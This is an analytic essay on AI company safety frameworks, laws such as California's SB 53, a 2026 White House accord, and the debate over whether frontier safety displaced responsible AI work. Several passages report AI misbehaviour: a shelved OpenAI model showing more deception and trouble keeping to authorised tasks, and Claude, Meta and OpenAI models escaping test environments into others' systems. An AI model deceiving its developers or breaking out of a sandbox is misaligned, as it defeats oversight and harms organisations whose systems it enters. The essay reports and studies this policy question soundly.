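A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it gives novices, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help in creating a known threat. The help must let them do more than they could have done with the tools available in 2021. The fixed date matters because if OpenAI compared each model with the one before, a series of small improvements could add up to a dangerous capability without any single model seeming to contribute much.

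If a model reaches High, OpenAI may not deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI must have suitable security controls while developing it. A model reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering process through connected equipment without human help. OpenAI must then have safeguards during development, even if it never intends to release the model. OpenAI found that its deep research model, before safeguards, was close to being able to give novices meaningful help with known biological threats.

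Words like "meaningful" and "sufficiently" leave a lot to the company's judgment. Still, an employee who wanted to delay a launch could cite a written rule, which Microsoft's ethics and society team had lacked when it objected to the image generator.

Discrimination is hard to fit into a scheme based on capability thresholds, because a model can treat people unfairly without becoming more capable. Only two of the twelve frameworks that METR compared list it as a risk. Cohere includes outputs that lead to illegal discrimination, and Nvidia includes unlawful discrimination "at-scale". Neither framework has capability thresholds. Both companies pay more attention to the field in which a customer uses the model, which is closer to how responsible AI offices work.

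### Who published a framework

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the Seoul summit. Sixteen companies originally signed the Seoul commitments, and four more joined later. By March 2025, a month after the Paris summit, twelve of the twenty had published what METR counted as a frontier safety policy: the three early companies plus Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia and xAI. Meta and Microsoft published theirs in February 2025, just before the summit. xAI had only a draft that month and adopted the final version in August.

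The total had not changed by December 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six signatories with no framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had published a summary of its existing AI governance but no framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Ten of the original sixteen had kept the promise to publish, at least in form. The three best-known of these had started publishing frameworks before they made the promise.

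The frameworks are uneven. By METR's count, nine of the twelve contain capability thresholds, nine contain conditions for halting deployment and eight contain conditions for halting development. Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42 have conditions for halting both, and Cohere has neither. The most demanding part of the Seoul text was the commitment not to develop or deploy a model that is too dangerous, so publishing a framework is weak evidence that a company accepted the text in full.

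### Revisions, and a model that OpenAI held back

Companies may revise their frameworks as long as they publish their reasons, and revisions have both removed and added risks. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion, the category closest to the social harms that ethics teams studied. The second version, from April 2025, dropped it. Google DeepMind's third version covers harmful manipulation, along with the risk that a model will act against its developers' intentions.

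The most important loosening came from Anthropic, whose Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was the first of these frameworks. Earlier versions committed the company to stop training a model if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Version 3, from February 2026, dropped the unconditional promise. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the world might not be any safer. That argument has some merit, but it applied equally in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. The new version also separated the steps Anthropic would take alone from those it recommended for the whole industry, and added regular public reports on risk. Outsiders therefore get more information, but the company has more room to continue when its safeguards are behind.

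The clearest example of a company holding back a model over its own safety standards came in September 2026, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of those standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The problems included more deception and trouble keeping to authorised tasks, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

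This is good evidence that safety tests can stop a commercial launch, at least for some weeks. It is less clearly evidence for the threshold system, because deception was not one of the three categories in the 2025 framework, and the reported trouble was the model's behavior rather than a dangerous skill that someone could misuse. A model that ignores its instructions is also a worse product, so there may have been a commercial reason for the delay as well.

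### From voluntary frameworks to law

California was the first American state to put such frameworks into law. Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that covers, among other things, their thresholds for catastrophic risk. A company that breaks its own published policy therefore breaks the law and faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But the company still writes the policy and can choose a modest one. The law also defines catastrophe narrowly, as roughly more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, a definition that excludes ordinary discrimination.

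The European Union took a similar approach in its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The Code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they meet binding duties under the AI Act. Signatories must define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

In both places, legislators and regulators adopted a device that companies had already built for themselves. This somewhat supports the worry about influence in Fagan's sense, whether or not anyone lobbied for it. The adoption also made some of the companies' promises enforceable.

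### The accord of September 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026, returned to voluntary promises. All six had already published frontier safety frameworks. According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which quotes the accord at length, each company agreed to four layers of control. It will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and make sure models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team will check that these controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator will check them independently, and a committee of independent board members will receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

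The promise about hacking followed real incidents. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, noted that Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar escapes from testing.

The accord is firmer than the Seoul text on outside checks, since a company can no longer say it has none. It is weaker on when to stop, because none of its four layers includes a threshold or a promise to withhold a model. Webindia123's account of the text does not mention bias, privacy or discrimination. Trump told reporters that the companies "have to self-police" and called the accord morally binding (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

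By the end of December, each signatory is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies also aim to hold a first board review by then. No date has been set for the auditors to finish their work.

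## Critics and defenders on whether frontier safety replaced responsible AI

The White House accord of September 2026 reportedly contains nothing about bias or privacy, but Microsoft's responsible AI staff still receive hundreds of sensitive-use cases a year. Some critics think frontier safety displaced the older work. Others think companies kept regulating themselves and only changed which issues they addressed. Defenders say severe risks required new methods and the older work continued alongside them. At least one writer thinks the dispute mainly helps the companies.

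### The displacement argument

Days before the White House announced its commitments, Lazar and Nelson (2023) observed in *AI safety on whose terms?* that major AI companies were "purportedly investing heavily" in safety research while cutting the trust and safety teams that dealt with harms from existing systems. Seth Lazar is a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alondra Nelson had been acting director of the White House's science and technology office. They added that governments were also taking an interest, and that Britain was putting £100 million into a taskforce on the models behind products like ChatGPT.

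Lazar and Nelson thought the technical agenda of safety research was too narrow and wanted "sociotechnical" work, which studies a model together with the people and institutions around it. They did not ask for less safety research. That November, Lazar helped run a meeting between safety researchers and specialists in fairness and accountability, described in Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024). Their article therefore supports the claim that companies had the balance wrong more than it supports the claim that one field grows only when the other shrinks.

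Amba Kak, executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group, was more concerned about who set the agenda. She saw "a complete industry capture of this conversation" in the AI Safety Summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and feared that rules written on the industry's terms would entrench a handful of companies. Three of the summit's four round tables on risk covered subjects related to catastrophe, and the other covered democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers answered that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to handle bias and misinformation.

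A broader version of the argument is that talk of human extinction makes people care less about present harms. Earlier in 2023, *Nature*'s editors urged people to stop discussing "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a line quoted in the essay *Big bang, low bar*. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this idea in three online experiments with 10,800 people. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or stressed its benefits. They were much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe, and the catastrophe headlines did not reduce their concern about immediate harms.

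This is good evidence about people who read headlines. But companies and governments have to divide up staff, money and meeting time, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments do not show what happens to funding and regulatory attention.

### Testing displacement as a cause

Most of the cuts to responsible AI teams came well before companies started frontier safety work, which suggests that frontier safety did not push responsible AI out. Meta, Twitter and Microsoft had all cut ethics teams before the commitments of July 2023. Meta split up another team afterwards, but it did not move its members to a safety team.

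An earlier interest in frontier models could still have played a part. It did at Microsoft, where Montgomery described pressure to ship OpenAI's models, but that interest was in selling them. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about public debate. Critics say that talk of existential risk, a risk to humanity's survival, drives hype and investment. The paper argues for a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment and faster development then made more people worry. Inside companies, the same commercial race could have weakened ethics teams and created a demand for frontier safety, without either causing the other.

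No public budget shows money moving from an ethics team to a safety team. The companies that cut ethics teams were also mostly not the ones that published the early frontier safety frameworks, which came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Microsoft and Meta published theirs only in 2025, about two years after most of their cuts, so a direct transfer of money at those two companies in 2022 or 2023 looks unlikely.

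The best evidence on the other side is a count of research papers. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI that five leading companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. With a language model's help, they picked out 1,178 on safety and reliability and sorted them by subject. The companies increasingly concentrated their research on alignment and on testing models before release, and gave less attention to bias. By the end, they write, only academics were addressing ethics and bias. 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes subjects such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion.

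Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and the influence of ideas about existential risk, in which the danger comes from the model itself rather than from how people use it. Their data cannot be used to tell these two causes apart. The universities devoted only 6% of their papers to the same high-stakes subjects, so the neglect extends well beyond companies. Google DeepMind's published output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, possibly for competitive reasons, and a company that stops publishing on bias may still be working on it. The sample covers only generative AI, so a fairness study of ordinary loan-scoring software would not count. Even so, the shift in subjects is what one would expect if frontier safety had displaced responsible AI, and it is stronger evidence than a handful of layoffs.

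### OpenAI's safety teams

If companies had come to favour frontier safety over responsible AI, one would expect their safety teams to be secure. OpenAI's were not.

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by co-founder Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike, to work out how people could control an AI system smarter than all of them combined. The company promised the team processing power for its experiments, amounting to "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". According to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn 2024), nobody told the team whether this meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or very little for three years and most of it in the fourth. The promise also covered only the capacity OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it would become a smaller share of the total as the company bought more chips.

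Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20%. Executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips between quarterly budgets. The team did publish experiments on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but the shortage held up its more ambitious ideas. Five of the sources said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss chief executive Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another said the problem had existed from the start.

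Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024. OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Leike wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, replied that OpenAI needed to "keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". They emphasized testing the models OpenAI was building more than theorizing about how to control much later ones. That research preference is reasonable, but it does not explain the team's shortage of chips. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. Kahn's sources were anonymous, but several gave the same account, and Leike had publicly complained of the shortage.

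Later that month OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee to advise its board, as Fortune (2024) reported. In early 2026 the company disbanded a seven-person group, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The group's job was to promote OpenAI's mission of making advanced AI benefit everyone, so its closure is weaker evidence about safety research than the end of Superalignment.

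The changes of summer 2026 affected work more central to frontier safety. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reported in July that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, was leaving as OpenAI put safety and research under one vice-president. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assesses whether models could cause catastrophes. Dent (2026) repeated the report in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team still exists, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

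Microsoft and Meta had also moved specialists into product groups. This similarity suggests that commercial pressure affects any team that asks for time or chips, whether it studies bias or extinction risk. However, OpenAI is only one company, and reassigning people doesn't necessarily end their work. About two months after the July merger, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it performed poorly in alignment tests.

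### The continuity argument

Other critics see less of a change, because companies now write their own thresholds and test their own models, as they used to write their own AI principles and review their own products.

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, offers the most systematic support for this view. He rated six ways of governing powerful technology, from American medical device rules to nuclear inspections, against six requirements taken from political theory. He rated voluntary commitments by frontier AI companies worst, with failures on legitimacy, accountability, resilience and "non-domination", which requires that people affected by a decision can effectively challenge it. His main reason is that the companies define safety, judge whether they have achieved it and interpret the results. When OpenAI closed its Superalignment team, no outside body could demand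 an explanation.

Rost acknowledges that one person made all these ratings, and he does not compare the commitments with the earlier responsible AI principles. But the criticism of the commitments also applies to those principles. Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI applied Microsoft's own standard, and no outsider could object when the company closed its ethics and society team.

Rost also grants that these companies have invested more in safety than any law required. The newer promises have since become firmer in ways that the older ones did not. California can penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework, and the companies in the 2026 accord have agreed to outside auditors. Companies still regulate themselves, but governments have made parts of that self-regulation enforceable or open to outside checks, mainly for severe risks.

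Two weeks after the Bletchley summit, Brian Chen, policy director of the research institute Data & Society, argued in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* (Chen, 2023) that the word "safety" narrows the remedies people can ask for. He expected activists to end up enforcing audits, evaluations and reporting rules, while the surveillance and weak position of workers that make AI profitable went unchallenged. He drew on the political scientist Naomi Murakawa's history of the Truman administration, which promised Black Americans safety from lawless violence. Policy then turned to modernising the police, and violence by the state itself became harder to challenge.

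Chen agrees that AI should be safe, and he credits ethics teams, among others, with strengthening privacy and reducing bias. But sensitive-use reviews are administrative procedures too, so his objection also applies to much of responsible AI. Governments can also require audits while passing laws on privacy or workers' rights, so his argument is strongest where companies offer audits as a substitute for such laws.

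### The addition argument

Vice-President Kamala Harris made a similar defence around the time of the Bletchley summit, in a speech that Chen quotes. She wanted governments to address "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals and vulnerable groups. Fabrizio Gilardi, one of the two researchers behind the headline experiments, likewise told the University of Zurich that public debate should not be "either-or".

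A practical argument supports this position. A review of how a customer will use a system can reveal that hiring software treats women unfairly, but it is poorly suited to determining whether the underlying model could help a novice produce a virus. That takes tests like the Virology Capabilities Test and specialists in biology, whose expertise fairness teams would have lacked even with more funding.

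The older work has also continued in some form, including Microsoft's sensitive-use reviews and Anthropic's research on discriminatory outputs. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists a community safety report with new protections for teenagers on 30 October 2026 and a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads ten days later. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), safety research has broadened in response to criticism that it neglected AI's effects on society, and now includes more work on governance and the safety of whole systems.

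This evidence does not show how much influence the older responsible AI work has. Protecting teenagers is valuable, but it is not research on discrimination. A company can also publish a report while giving its staff little power to delay a product. Only two of the sixteen White House signatories could show that they empowered their trust and safety teams. Meta's 2025 decision to automate most of its risk assessments is also hard to describe as an addition to responsible AI work.

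### How far the two research fields overlap

Whether safety and ethics teams can do each other's work depends partly on how much their research overlaps. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used keywords to sort 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Only 9.5% of the papers used terms from both safety and ethics, and 83.1% of collaborations were between researchers in the same field.

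Roytburg and Miller also found that the best-connected 5% of authors appear on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors that link safety to ethics. The figure was still 86.4% when they shuffled the labels at random, so most of this concentration comes from how co-authorship works in general. By their keyword measure, 51% of authors with at least two papers had touched on both fields, so "schism", their word for the divide, is a little strong.

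In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) used a language model to score how far 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 AI safety papers engaged with the other field's concerns. They classed 95.4% as disengaged. Only 32 papers rejected the other field's framing outright, and this was more than four times as common among ethics papers as among safety papers. Another 59 made a serious attempt to connect the two fields.

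The 95.4% figure probably exaggerates the hostility. A paper about a narrow technical fault counts as disengaged if it does not discuss fairness, although few readers would expect it to. The researchers' scores also agreed only moderately with the model's until they had read the model's explanations and revised some of their judgments.

Papers on AI ethics and AI safety both cover opaque models, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance. But almost all the work on racial disparities and on people's ability to contest automated decisions is in ethics, while the work on catastrophic risk and hidden backdoors in models is in safety. A company that hires one kind of researcher does not automatically get the other's expertise. This supports the claim that frontier safety needed new people, but it also means safety staff are unlikely to fill the gap when a company lets its ethics staff go.

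### A shared opponent

Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy*, written by a member of the safety community, argues that both camps should worry more about corporate lobbying. Researchers such as Deborah Raji had accused safety groups of distracting lawmakers from algorithmic bias. The article replies that these groups' spending was tiny compared with the industry's. Meta had thirty lobbyists working on AI in the United States, and two-thirds of the meetings that members of the European Parliament held about AI in 2023 were with companies and trade associations. Both camps had supported the EU's AI Act and Biden's executive order.

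The article also quotes Nick Clegg, then a senior Meta executive, who wanted less attention to "speculative future risks" and more to "current problems". Meta had closed one responsible AI team and split up another, yet it was using present harms to play down frontier safety. This is the opposite of what one would expect from the displacement argument, and it suggests that companies emphasize whichever concern suits them.

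Kak's remarks at the time of the Bletchley summit are a good reply to the common-opponent argument. She said that wanting regulation was not enough, because the industry could shape the rules to its own advantage. Two groups that both want a law can still disagree about whether it should deal with biological weapons or hiring software, and about how far to trust the companies that help write it. A common opponent gives them a reason to cooperate, but it does not settle how a company or a legislature should divide its money.

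### From safety to security

In 2025 both camps lost influence with governments, responsible AI more than frontier safety. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February, fifteen months after founding it. The institute's remit moved towards national security and, Rost notes, excludes bias and discrimination. Much of the frontier safety agenda survived, because the institute went on testing frontier models for skills such as hacking and self-replication. It still depends on companies for access to their models and cannot block a release.

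The United States went further in June 2025, when the Trump administration renamed the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that national security had been used as a pretext for "censorship and regulations" and that standards would no longer limit innovators. The centre was to evaluate and promote American AI, keep it secure, and resist burdensome foreign rules. According to Rost, the United States also withdrew from joint testing with other countries' institutes. The programme still covered weapons and cyberattacks because they are security problems, but that reason did not extend to discrimination or to the broader idea that a government should slow down a dangerous model.

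The administration had changed its position again by autumn 2026, when it obtained the accord on internal controls and audits. In October it gave the centre a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which contains neither "safety" nor "security".
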